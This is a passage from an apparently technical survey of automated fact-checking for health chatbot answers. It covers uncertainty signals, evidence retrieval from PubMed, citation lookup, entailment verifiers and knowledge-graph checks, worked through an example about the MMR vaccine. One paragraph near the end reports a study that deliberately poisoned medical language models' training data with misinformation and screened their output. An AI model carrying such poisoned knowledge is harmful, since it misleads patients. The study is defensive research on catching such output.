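If the training text repeats "one dose protects for life" often enough, all ten samples may agree on it. The semantic entropy is then 0, as it would be for a well-established fact. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors and aim to detect only confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that may change on another attempt. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024).

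Cho and colleagues compared semantic entropy with probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions. On four models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, semantic entropy had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.60. Probes reached 0.80 to 0.94, even on questions not in their training data. On more ordinary questions, the probes lost their advantage over asking the model to estimate whether an answer was true.

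The TruthfulQA result suggests that probes can sometimes detect a myth from a model's activations even when the model's answers repeat it with confidence. But those probes were trained on hundreds of misconceptions that people had already labelled as false, and the answers were ready-made. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". On that account, a probe would give similar readings for a fact and for a myth the model recalls easily. No test described here shows a probe detecting popular health myths in a chatbot's own answers.

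Models also make confident errors on topics other than myths. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers that models gave even though other tests showed they had learned the right ones. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), put the share at about 20% for a Mistral model in one setting. Retrieval can also create false confidence. If a chatbot answers from the CDC's rewritten autism page, all ten samples draw on the same text and may well agree.

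The checker can also make the reverse error and flag a true claim because the model is unsure of it. For example, the Danish study of MMR and autism is real, but a model whose training data rarely included the study's exact size might give a different number each time, and the checker would flag the correct one.

For the MMR answer, repeated sampling would probably work out as follows.

| Claim | Likely result of asking again | Consequence |
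|---|---|---|
| C1 | The same finding each time | Passes, correctly |
| C2 | Mostly "two doses" if the model learned the schedule; "one" each time if it learned the myth | Caught in the first case, missed in the second |
| C3 | Similar advice, often without the conditions | Passes, and the gap remains |
| C4 | A different number or a different trial | Caught |

C4 is the most useful claim to catch. The checker still needs outside evidence for C2 and C3, so low uncertainty is a poor reason to skip the search.

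### What access each signal requires

Many health chatbots run on a closed model, which the deployer can use only by sending text and receiving text back. *SENECA* (2026) calls methods that need only sampled answers "black-box" and those that also need token probabilities "grey-box". Probes require more access than either type of method.

| Signal | What the deployer needs | With a closed model |
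|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, discrete semantic entropy | Permission to ask repeatedly | Available, at several times the cost |
| Token perplexity and entropy, standard semantic entropy | The probability of each token | Only if the company supplies it |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Normally unavailable |

Farquhar and colleagues had to use the discrete version for GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't release token probabilities at the time. It performed about as well as the standard version on the models where they could run both. Probes have no substitute that works without the model's weights, which are needed to compute activations and which OpenAI keeps secret. OpenAI could run a probe itself and return the scores, but a deployer can't add one.

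A deployer can instead pass the chatbot's answer through a second, open model and probe that model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, averaging the activations over the answer's tokens. The probe takes less than half a millisecond, so nearly all the time is spent running the second model. The deployer must train the probe on the second model's activations. When Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on one model to a model from a different family, it did no better than chance.

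This arrangement measures the second model's internal response to the answer rather than the chatbot's own uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues found that probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to recognise which of its claims are true. A deployer who pairs a leading closed chatbot with a small open model would face the same problem.

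## Finding the evidence in health databases

A model's uncertainty may suggest that C4 is invented, but the checker needs a document to show that vaccination schedules include a second dose of MMR. The checker's builder has already chosen which sources to trust. Retrieval has to find the few passages that settle one claim among what may be millions.

### From claim to passage

Take C2, the claim that one dose of the MMR vaccine gives full, lifelong protection. The checker first rewrites it as a query. A search for the claim's own words favours documents that repeat the claim, so the query should name the topic and leave the answer open. For PubMed, a language model might write:

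(MMR OR "measles-mumps-rubella vaccine") AND ("one dose" OR "single dose") AND (effectiveness OR immunity)

If a query returns nothing, the checker can drop its last condition and try again. Wang, Ma and Ni (2026), in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, built an agent that works this way. It writes a query, reads up to five abstracts and decides whether to search again, with a limit of five searches.

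A search can match words or meanings. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a passage by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is roughly ln(N ÷ n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million passages, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a weight of 6.9, and one that occurs in 100,000 has a weight of 2.3. BM25 works well for drug names, but it can't match "jab" to "vaccine".

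Semantic search uses an encoder to turn the query and every passage into vectors, then ranks passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's. Its weakness is that "one dose is enough" and "one dose is not enough" may have very similar vectors.

Many systems therefore combine the two. They rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 and compute

R = αS + (1 − α)B,

where S is the semantic score, B the keyword score and α the weight on meaning. Suppose a plain-language leaflet has S = 0.9 and B = 0.2, and a journal abstract has S = 0.6 and B = 0.9. With α at 0.9, the leaflet wins by 0.83 to 0.63. With α at 0.5, the abstract wins by 0.75 to 0.55.

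Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tried eleven values of α on 166 SciFact claims and chose 0.9. For 156 claims, the top five sentences included one that annotators had marked as evidence, compared with 155 when ranking by meaning alone and 154 by keywords alone. The choice of method mattered more for the single top sentence, where the counts were 93, 92 and 81. The search was easy because the program looked only in the abstract that contained the evidence.

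The checker then uses a reranker, a model that processes the claim and one passage together and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing vectors computed in advance, so the checker runs the reranker only on the best candidates from the first search. The reranker can rank a passage about one dose of the hepatitis B vaccine lower, because the passage shares many words with C2 but is irrelevant to it.

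The checker then keeps a handful of passages, with enough of the surrounding text to preserve exceptions. On a drug label, for example, the warning about dehydrated children may come several paragraphs after the dose. The checker should store each passage with its publisher, country, web address or database number, publication date and download date. Wang and colleagues' agent records each paper's PubMed number and an exact sentence from the abstract. During training, a simple program penalised the agent whenever the number was missing from its search results or the sentence didn't closely match the abstract. A live checker could run the same test on every quotation.

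### Lay wording and other languages

Research abstracts mostly don't use the everyday words that parents and chatbots use. Wang and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters. They gave GPT-5.2 both research claims from SciFact and the public's health claims from HealthFC. One of the systems they compared was CER (*Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, 2025), which fetches PubMed text without reformulating its search.

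| How GPT-5.2 got its evidence | Accuracy on SciFact | Accuracy on HealthFC |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.5% | 60.9% |
| CER | 78.5% | 54.1% |
| Repeated PubMed searches | 81.2% | 72.5% |
| Repeated Google searches | 82.7% | 74.0% |

On the public's claims, CER did worse than no search. Wang and colleagues think this is because SciFact's claims come from PubMed, so their wording is already close to that of the abstracts. An agent that searches repeatedly can try "febrile seizure" if "fit" fails. The test included only claims with a definite answer, so a system lost points when it replied "not enough information". Google may also have had an unfair advantage on HealthFC, because it could return the fact-checks that the labels came from.

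Language is another obstacle, since most PubMed abstracts are in English. A checker for another language can translate the claim before searching or use a multilingual encoder, but either method may find a document that is correct but doesn't apply in the user's country. For example, Japan withdrew its MMR vaccine in 1993 and moved to one without the mumps component. A Japanese parent's question about this vaccine, translated into English, would bring back schedules for a different product.

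### Fetching documents before or after the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches before the chatbot writes, using the parent's question as the query. "Is MMR safe for a one-year-old?" will retrieve pages about safety. Those pages may not mention how long protection lasts or what to give for a fever, so the model may write C2 and C3 from its training data. Searching after the answer, with each claim as a query, takes four searches instead of one but covers what the chatbot wrote. It is also the only way to look for the trial in C4, because that trial first appears in the chatbot's answer.

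Košprdić and colleagues built VerifAI, a system that fetches PubMed abstracts, has a model write an answer that cites them, and then compares the answer with the cited abstracts. The comparison can catch a misreported abstract, but it won't reveal an important paper that the first search missed, because the program doesn't search again.

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested how fetching documents before answering changes a chatbot's responses. They built six Japanese chatbots from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now long out of date. Two answered from the Cancer Information Service (CIS), the public website of Japan's National Cancer Center, two answered from the top Google results, and two had no retrieval. Between May and September 2024, the team asked each chatbot the same 62 questions once, with an instruction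 to admit when it didn't know. CIS covered half of the questions, and the team based the other half on Yahoo! Answers posts about topics that CIS didn't cover.

One researcher graded all 372 replies and took doubtful ones to a physician with long experience in cancer information. The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained invented names, false information or potentially harmful claims without evidence, such as a claim that a particular mushroom works against cancer.

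| Source and model | Gave no answer | Hallucinated, of 62 questions | Hallucinated, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS, GPT-4 | 40 (65%) | 0 | 0% |
| CIS, GPT-3.5 | 32 (52%) | 2 (3%) | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 32 (52%) | 8 (13%) | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 12 (19%) | 14 (23%) | 28% |
| None, GPT-4 | 0 | 23 (37%) | 37% |
| None, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 25 (40%) | 40% |

The Google chatbots look much worse in the last column, calculated from the study's counts, than in the one before it. Much of the apparent gain from Google came from the chatbots declining to answer. The study's abstract gives hallucination rates of 6% and 10% for the Google chatbots, but those cover only the 31 questions that CIS could answer. On the other 31, the rates were 19% and 35%.

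The CIS chatbots declined all 31 questions outside their source, as intended. But GPT-4 with CIS also declined nine of the 31 questions whose answers were on the website, and GPT-3.5 with CIS declined one. GPT-4 with CIS made no errors on the 22 it answered, while GPT-4 without retrieval made 12 in 31. After adjusting for the model, the team estimated that the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times higher with Google than with CIS (confidence interval 1.2 to 17.5), and 16.1 times higher with no retrieval (3.7 to 50.0). These intervals are wide, so the ranking of the three approaches is more certain than the size of the differences between them.

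A parent who gets no answer may ask a different chatbot, and the study didn't track what people do next. Its result is still a good reason to use a narrow, reliable collection when the developer can accept many refusals.

### Looking up the trial in C4

C4 gives no title, author or year, so the checker should first ask the chatbot for a reference. It can then check the reply in four steps:

1. If the reference includes a PubMed number or a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), fetch that record and compare titles.
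2. Search for the title in several indexes.
3. Compare the authors, journal and year.
4. Read the abstract to see whether the study supports the claim.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, used the first three steps to grade 24,518 model responses. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and, in April and July 2026, asked models without web access to supply it. A program searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for each title, and a person reviewed possible matches with a similarity of at least 0.90. The search found no such paper for 55.4% of responses. Ministral 3B had the highest rate, 98.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, 10.2%. However, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated.

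The results also show why no step is enough alone. One model gave the exact title of a real heart study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. A checker that only tested whether the number belonged to a real paper would have accepted this citation. When the title and number did point to the same real paper, the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had invented the rest.

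Fabricated titles can also resemble real ones. In a small pilot described in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), Gemini caught nine of ten non-existent references and missed one whose title was close to that of a real publication. Ordinary software should therefore do the lookup. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a language model connected to a database can still corrupt details while processing the search results, so the software should copy the record directly.

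If the chatbot defends C4 by citing the 2019 Danish cohort study, the citation passes the first three steps because the paper is real. It fails the fourth because the study wasn't a trial, followed far more than 40,000 children and didn't test ibuprofen. If the chatbot can't supply any reference, the checker can search PubMed for large MMR trials, but such a vague search can do little to confirm or refute the claim.

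A search can miss a real paper even when the reference is complete. The pipeline in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorts references into existing, fabricated and unresolved. People who checked a sample of 100 agreed with 97% of its "existing" labels and 88% of its "fabricated" ones. The unresolved group included both real papers with incomplete records and invented references that partly matched real papers. A checker needs an unresolved category because telling a user that a real study is fake is also misinformation.

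### What PubMed added in the CARE-XAI study

In August 2026, Deka and Singh tested whether searching a research database improves the verdict on claims like C1 and C2. They used CARE-XAI, their collection of 17,803 examples from five sources, and held back 1,752 for the test. For each of these, a program wrote a PubMed query, fetched titles and abstracts, reranked them and saved the best, so that every model received the same documents.

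They compared three medical versions of BERT with Gemma and Qwen language models, and gave some systems the claim alone, some the claim with the retrieved abstracts, and some the claim with the reference evidence from the original datasets. The average macro-F1 scores for systems that gave only a verdict were:

| Input | BERT-type classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.547 | 0.331 |
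| Claim and retrieved PubMed abstracts | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| Claim and reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

The bottom row shows that both kinds of model can use good evidence. The middle row shows that this search rarely found such evidence, and that the classifiers would have done better without the search. About a third of the test examples share their evidence text with other parts of the collection, which may inflate the scores in the bottom row in particular.

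Other language models also had to write out the evidence for their verdicts. The best of these scored 0.450 without retrieval and 0.431 with it. Fine-tuning on CARE-XAI's training examples raised the best score without retrieval to 0.483.

For 477 test claims, Deka and Singh knew which article the label was based on. The search included that article in its top ten results for only 22.4% of the claims (a recall of 0.224). Even this overstates how well the search worked, because 94 of the 107 articles it found belonged to PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. For the other four sources together, it found 13 of 372. It found none of the 90 SciFact articles, which is odd because SciFact's claims are drawn from research papers. Mismatched article numbers may be part of the reason. Retrieval still improved the verdicts on SciFact, so other abstracts must have contained useful evidence,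 and recall of one particular article is a poor measure of whether a search helped.

### Measuring whether a passage helps

Bio-GRACE, Deka and Singh's own measure, looks at the verdict instead. It uses three probabilities that a verifier gives to the correct label: with the claim alone (C), with the retrieved text (R) and with the reference evidence (G). For each claim where the reference evidence helps,

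recovery = (R − C) ÷ (G − C),

limited to the range from −1 to 1. The score is the average over those claims. A score of 1 means that the search helped as much as the reference evidence, 0 means that it made no difference, and a negative score means that it did harm.

The correct label for C2 is "contradicted". Suppose a verifier gives that label a probability of 0.50 from the claim alone and 0.90 when it also has the Cochrane review. The search instead returns an abstract reporting that most children still have measles antibodies ten years after one dose. This is true and on topic, but it seems to support the claim, and the probability falls to 0.30. Recovery is (0.30 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50) = −0.5. If the search had returned a report on mumps outbreaks among children with one dose, and the probability had risen to 0.80, recovery would have been 0.75.

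Across the test set, the average was negative for all three classifiers, from −0.11 to −0.20. With BioBERT, the retrieved abstracts turned 13.5% of verdicts from wrong to right and 28.2% from right to wrong. The results by source differ widely:

| Source | Bio-GRACE score |
|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.68 |
| SciFact | 0.44 |
| HealthVer | −0.03 |
| HealthFC | −0.22 |
| PUBHEALTH | −0.38 |

PUBHEALTH makes up more than half of the test set, so it largely determines the overall result. The score also depends on the verifier. On HealthFC, the abstracts lowered the classifiers' scores but raised the language models' macro-F1 from 0.335 to 0.471. Deka and Singh tested only one search pipeline on one database, so their result suggests caution about using PubMed abstracts to check public-health claims but doesn't show that retrieval is unhelpful in general.

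### Why a related abstract can mislead

In one of Deka and Singh's examples, a model correctly marked a claim about high blood pressure, weak immunity and COVID-19 risk as "unaddressed". After receiving abstracts on the same subject, it changed the verdict to "supported" because it treated the shared subject as agreement.

In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined how often passages fall short in this way. They split chatbot answers on mental health and pregnancy into claims and searched 30.3 million passages from PubMed, medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded 200 passages from each of four search methods. With the best method, a general-purpose Qwen3 encoder, 56.5% of passages matched the claim's subject directly, 42% clearly affirmed or contradicted something and 27% concerned the right patients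 or conditions. Only 14.5% met all five criteria, which also covered reliability and whether the text was cut off mid-thought. For MedCPT, an encoder trained specifically on medical searches, the figure was 2%.

Sometimes the database has the right passage, but comparing it with the claim takes arithmetic. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours and a passage that recommends 5–10 mg per kilogram. For a 60 kg adult, that is 300–600 mg, so the claim and the passage agree. For a 10 kg one-year-old, it is 50–100 mg. A checker can't use such a passage for C3 unless claim splitting has kept the child's weight.

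### Myths that research databases don't contain

Researchers study only questions they consider worth testing, which excludes most rumours. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is an exception, because the scare was large enough to prompt dozens of studies. The PUBHEALTH dataset includes a claim that a "Deep State" plot caused a train crash involving members of Congress. No medical abstract addresses this claim. A Qwen3.6 model correctly labelled it contradicted, but PubMed results led the model to change the label to unaddressed.

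Huang and colleagues measured what share of the evidence documents in four datasets also appeared in their own collection. It was 90% for SciFact, 42% for HealthVer, and 14% for CovidFact, whose evidence comes largely from news and other web pages.

Searching the whole web instead of the medical collection didn't help in their test. As the verifier, GPT-5.4 detected 22 of 86 sentences that clinicians had confirmed as false when it used the medical collection, 15 when it used Google and 13 when it used Google Scholar. A better approach is for a health checker to search the research together with a small set of pages in which health authorities and fact-checkers rebut known myths by name.

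### When to skip the search

Deka and Singh simulated a rule that used PubMed only for claims from SciFact and PubMedQA, the two sources with positive Bio-GRACE scores. These made up 195 of the 1,752 claims. The classifiers' macro-F1 rose to 0.567, compared with 0.547 for claims alone and 0.386 with retrieval for every claim. But they chose the rule using the same test data, and a live checker doesn't know which dataset a claim belongs to, so the gain shows only that choosing when to search could help.

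A live checker could instead choose the database by type of claim, and search PubMed only for claims about research findings. For C3, the program can look up the ibuprofen label by product name, which avoids ranking thousands of abstracts on fever. The reranker's score can also help the checker decide whether to use the results. In the CARE-XAI study, the top result averaged 8.5 for PubMedQA and −0.4 for PUBHEALTH, so a low score is a reason to discard the results. A high score gives little assurance that the results will help, because the top result for HealthFC averaged 5.1 and the abstracts still misled the classifiers.

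Skipping PubMed shouldn't mean accepting a verdict based on the claim's wording alone. If no suitable source exists, the honest label is unaddressed.

### No evidence found and evidence against

Wang and colleagues point out that "unaddressed" can describe two different situations. In SciFact, "not enough information" means that a small collection of papers didn't contain the answer, which may well exist elsewhere. In HealthFC, it means that human fact-checkers looked and found either no evidence anywhere or conflicting evidence, so only the HealthFC label gives a parent information about medicine.

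An empty search is stronger evidence that a study is invented if the search usually finds studies that exist. Suppose half of the studies a chatbot mentions are invented, and a title lookup finds 95% of the real ones. If the lookup finds nothing, the chance that the study is invented rises from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05), or 95%. If the search finds only 22.4% of real articles, as in the CARE-XAI study, the chance rises only to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.776), or 56%. C4 is closer to the second case unless it has a title, which brings it closer to the first.

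Evidence against a claim must come from a document that conflicts with it, as Cochrane's mumps estimate conflicts with C2. A large study that looked for a harm and didn't find it is also evidence, so the Danish cohort supports C1. An empty search for "MMR autism" would not support it. The checker should therefore record the collections it searched, the queries it used and the date, so that a reviewer can tell whether a search that found nothing was thorough.

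## Judging whether the evidence supports the claim

After retrieval, the verifier determines what each of a handful of passages implies about the claim. This is a narrower task than determining whether the claim is true. If the verifier compares "MMR does not cause autism" with the CDC's rewritten page and outputs "contradicted", the label correctly describes the page, and the error is in the choice of source.

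### Entailment and the three verdicts

A claim is "supported" if the passage entails it, meaning that a careful reader who accepted the passage would also have to accept the claim. It is "contradicted" if that reader would have to reject it, and "unaddressed" if the passage leaves the matter open. A verifier usually gives each verdict a probability and picks the most probable one.

Evidence can entail a claim without the claim entailing the evidence. "One dose protects 95% of children against measles" entails "one dose protects most children against measles", but the second statement doesn't entail the first. A claim that goes slightly further than its evidence therefore isn't supported, even if nearly every word matches.

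| Claim | Passage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Cochrane review: no evidence of a link between MMR and autism | Supported | The review covers the large studies that C1 refers to |
| C2 | Same review: one dose gives 72% protection against mumps | Contradicted | 72% isn't full protection |
| C3 | Ibuprofen label: minimum age, dose by weight, warning about dehydration | Supported under conditions | The label allows less than the claim does |
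| C4 | Danish cohort study of 657,461 children | Unaddressed | It is a different study, and not a trial |

The Cochrane passage doesn't address "lifelong", but it contradicts C2's claim of full protection, and one contradicted part is enough to make the verdict "contradicted". C3 needs a fourth verdict, for claims that are true only under conditions they omit. "Supported" would be dangerous for a dehydrated child, "contradicted" would be wrong for most children, and "unaddressed" would ignore a relevant drug label. The verifier should return the missing conditions along with the verdict.

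### Where a related passage falls short

Evidence of no link is easy to confuse with a lack of evidence, because a summary could describe both as "no evidence of a link". "Studies found no increase in autism" supports C1, but "there are too few studies to tell" leaves it unaddressed. Official reviews found too few studies to tell whether the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine is linked to autism, so a verifier that treats every "no evidence" as proof of safety would overstate their findings.

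A source supports a claim about a dose only if the number, unit and treatment all match. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a GPT-4 system with web search that recommended 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way. The page the system cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less current.

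The evidence must also concern the same population as the claim. *MedRAGChecker* gives the example of a claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness that aspirin can trigger in these children, and the verifier gave a probability of 0.93 that the passages entailed the claim. A verifier could instead answer "unaddressed" whenever a passage concerns different people. Applied literally, that rule would exclude a study of two-year-olds as evidence about a one-year-old, so someone with medical training has to decide which differences matter.

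A study can also show that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other. The Danish cohort clearly supports C1, which is only the claim that studies found no link. It does not support "MMR protects against autism", even though the vaccinated children had a slightly lower rate of autism. The difference could be chance, and families who vaccinate may differ in other ways from those who don't.

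Finally, entailment does not measure the quality of the evidence. A report on three patients and a review of many large studies can both entail the same claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists three questions to ask about a source: does it exist, does it support the specific claim, and is it adequate for the user's situation, given its design, date, population and publisher? Entailment covers only the second question, so the checker still needs the rules for ranking sources.

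### Med-V1

Large models are expensive to run on every claim. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two much smaller verifiers, with 3 billion parameters each, trained at the US National Library of Medicine.

Human labels are scarce, so the team generated its training data. For each of a million PubMed articles, GPT-4o mini wrote one claim that the article would support and one that it would refute. The instructions discouraged "not" and "no" in the refuted claims because those words would have made them too easy to spot. A search then found the ten closest articles for each claim, giving about 20 million claim-article pairs. These articles may support the claim, contradict it or not address it, much as in real use.

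GPT-4o mini scored the pairs on a five-point scale.

| Score | Relation of the article to the claim |
|---|---|
| +2 | Explicit, strong support |
| +1 | Indirect or tentative support |
| 0 | Irrelevant, insufficient, or about different subjects, treatments or measurements |
| −1 | Mixed or indirect evidence against |
| −2 | Clear, direct refutation |

When a claim's articles received mixed scores, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini also scored the claim-article pairs. The team kept a pair if two of the three models agreed and the third was no more than one point away, which left 1.5 million examples, each with a written explanation. In a sample of 100, these labels matched the consensus of three annotators with biomedical training 74 times, while the individual annotators matched it 54, 57 and 69 times. However, the team had discarded the pairs on which the models disagreed most, so the sample was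 probably easier than average.

Jin and colleagues first trained the small models to reproduce the explanations and scores. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of

0.5 × (2 − distance from the correct score).

If the correct score is −2, the model gets 1 point for −2, 0.5 for −1, 0 for a neutral score and −1 for +2, so the largest penalty is for confusing support with refutation. This stage added less than one percentage point to average accuracy.

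For the test, the team combined five existing datasets into MedFact-Bench, which has 14,274 claim–article pairs and three labels. The figures below are averages over the five datasets.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two small models before this training | 0.511 and 0.515 |
| Med-V1, built on Llama 3.2 | 0.728 |
| Med-V1, built on Qwen2.5 | 0.732 |
| Frontier models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 0.717 to 0.736 |

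The frontier models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Even so, models of such different sizes score surprisingly close to one another, and the error analysis suggests that questionable labels in the dataset may be one reason. Two annotators reviewed 200 of Med-V1's apparent errors and found the model's answer acceptable in 127 cases and the claim too poor to judge in 12. For example, one claim listed several treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the article covered only some of them. Med-V1 answered "partial agreement", which is defensible, but the dataset's label was neutral.

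The other 61 were real errors. In 19, the model misread the evidence, missed part of it or added something. In 42, it described the evidence correctly but gave a verdict that didn't follow. For instance, it accepted a claim that febrile seizures make epilepsy more likely, even though it noted that the article didn't directly confirm this. A checker could catch some of these errors by testing whether the explanation agrees with the score.

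Faulty labels therefore explain part of the plateau near 0.73, but the review doesn't establish Med-V1's true accuracy. The annotators saw the model's reasoning, which may have swayed them. They also looked only at cases where the model and the label disagreed, so they couldn't find cases where both were wrong.

Two limits matter for the MMR answer. Med-V1's developers trained and tested it mainly on titles and abstracts, but the warning needed to judge C3 may be deep in a drug label. Also, a score of +1 can in practice mean either weak evidence for a whole claim or good evidence for part of one. C3 is the second case, and a parent needs to know which part the evidence supports.

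### Whether cited sources support the answer

When a chatbot cites sources, the checker can start by comparing each statement with the source it cites. Jin and colleagues used Med-V1 to make this comparison for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which answered 40 medical questions under seven citation instructions.

| Citation instruction | References matched to a PubMed record | Matched but unsupportive, GPT-4o | Matched but unsupportive, GPT-5 |
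|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard reference styles | 45–83% | 43–56% | 45–53% |
| PubMed number only | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| DOI only | A minority | Over 80% | 48% |

The PubMed numbers all matched a record because almost any plausible number belongs to some paper, usually on another subject. With the standard styles, the two models had similar error rates, but GPT-5 made 19 to 36 claims per answer, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o and about 10 for human experts, so GPT-5 gave readers more supported claims than GPT-4o and many more unsupported ones. The exact rates are uncertain because the version of Med-V1 used here disagrees with human labels on about a quarter of such pairs, and a claim supported only in the body of a paper counts as unsupported.

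Human authors also miscite their sources. The team ran Med-V1 on 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, and it judged that the cited source contradicted about 5% of them. Annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32, of which 17 concerned whether a treatment works. In one of the 32, a guideline credited exercise before knee replacement with better physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit. The other 68 flags included model errors, badly extracted claims and cases that needed the full text, so a person should review flags before anyone acts on them.

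*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of chatbots. Its program, SourceCheckup, splits a response into statements and compares each with the sources that the response cites. The test covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 statement–source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement. These results predate the current models.

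Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements tend to occur in the same responses. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but the actual share was slightly over half. The type of question may be one reason. Stanford HAI reported that in an early version of the study with GPT-4, only 30% of answers to questions based on a Reddit medical forum were fully supported, a lower share than for questions based on professional reference sites. GPT-4 was also the verifier in that version, and it agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

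An unsupported statement can still be true. If the chatbot cited a page about measles symptoms for C1, the page would not support C1, but that would not make C1 false. A bad citation is a reason for the checker to search for better evidence and perhaps remove the link.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of linked facts, such as "ibuprofen treats fever", that lets a checker test a claim without interpreting a passage. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, a system that does this with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links 3.4 million medical concepts.

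FAITH first has GPT-4o turn the answer into triples of subject, relation and object. It then matches each subject and object to a UMLS code, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) count as the same thing. Next it finds the shortest path between the two codes and computes, in essence,

score = similarity ÷ total cost of the steps.

Similarity measures how closely the relations along the path match the relation in the claim. This matters because "indication" and "contraindication" both link a drug to a disease but mean opposite things. The score is the similarity divided by the path's total penalty. A step adds a larger penalty if it passes through a very general concept or if its relation rarely occurs alongside the claim's relation in the graph. With a similarity of 0.8, a direct link might have a penalty of 1 and score 0.8, a path through one specific concept might have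 a penalty of 2.1 and score 0.38, and a path through a concept as general as "disease" might have a penalty of 3.7 and score 0.22. Negative scores indicate a contradiction.

If FAITH can't match an entity, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the answer's score. UMLS has no entry for a trial that never took place, so C4 would be excluded and the score would depend on the other claims. A link such as "MMR vaccine – prevents – measles" seems to support C2, but only because a simple triple can't record "one dose", "full" or "lifelong".

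Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 questions from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and official sources. FAITH's scores correlated at 0.70 with their ratings, compared with 0.08 for BLEU-4, which counts shared word sequences. FAITH was less reliable on individual claims. Its F1 for identifying the claim that clinicians marked as the most incorrect in an answer was 0.62. The marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time, but five random picks from an answer with ten claims would include it half the time.

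Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used knowledge graphs to screen the output of models they had deliberately trained on misinformation. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 of 0.857. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was wrong, and that share would rise in ordinary conversations. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, the screen runs in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware and works with any model.

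### Combining text and graph

MedRAGChecker uses both text and graph evidence. Its text verifier is a group of three small medical models trained to copy GPT-4.1's verdicts. They matched GPT-4.1 very well on "unaddressed" claims (F1 of 0.95) but poorly on "contradicted" ones (0.41), probably because the training data contained few contradictions. The program also scores each claim using the graph, then combines the two scores as log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

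For the aspirin claim, the text verifier's score of 0.93 converts to log-odds of 2.59, and the graph's score of 0.05 converts to −2.94. With a weight of 0.26 on the text and 0.74 on the graph, the total is −1.50. This converts back to a probability of 0.18, so the checker correctly rejects the claim.

A low graph score can also mean that the graph lacks the fact. MedRAGChecker compared DRKG, a graph built for finding new uses for drugs, with BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies. DRKG covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, and BioPortal covered 94.2%. With BioPortal, MedRAGChecker also added a gate that lets the graph change the verdict only if the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3. The checker labelled the following shares of claims as contradicted.

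| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | Text and DRKG | Text and BioPortal, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% | 9.1% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% | 13.5% |

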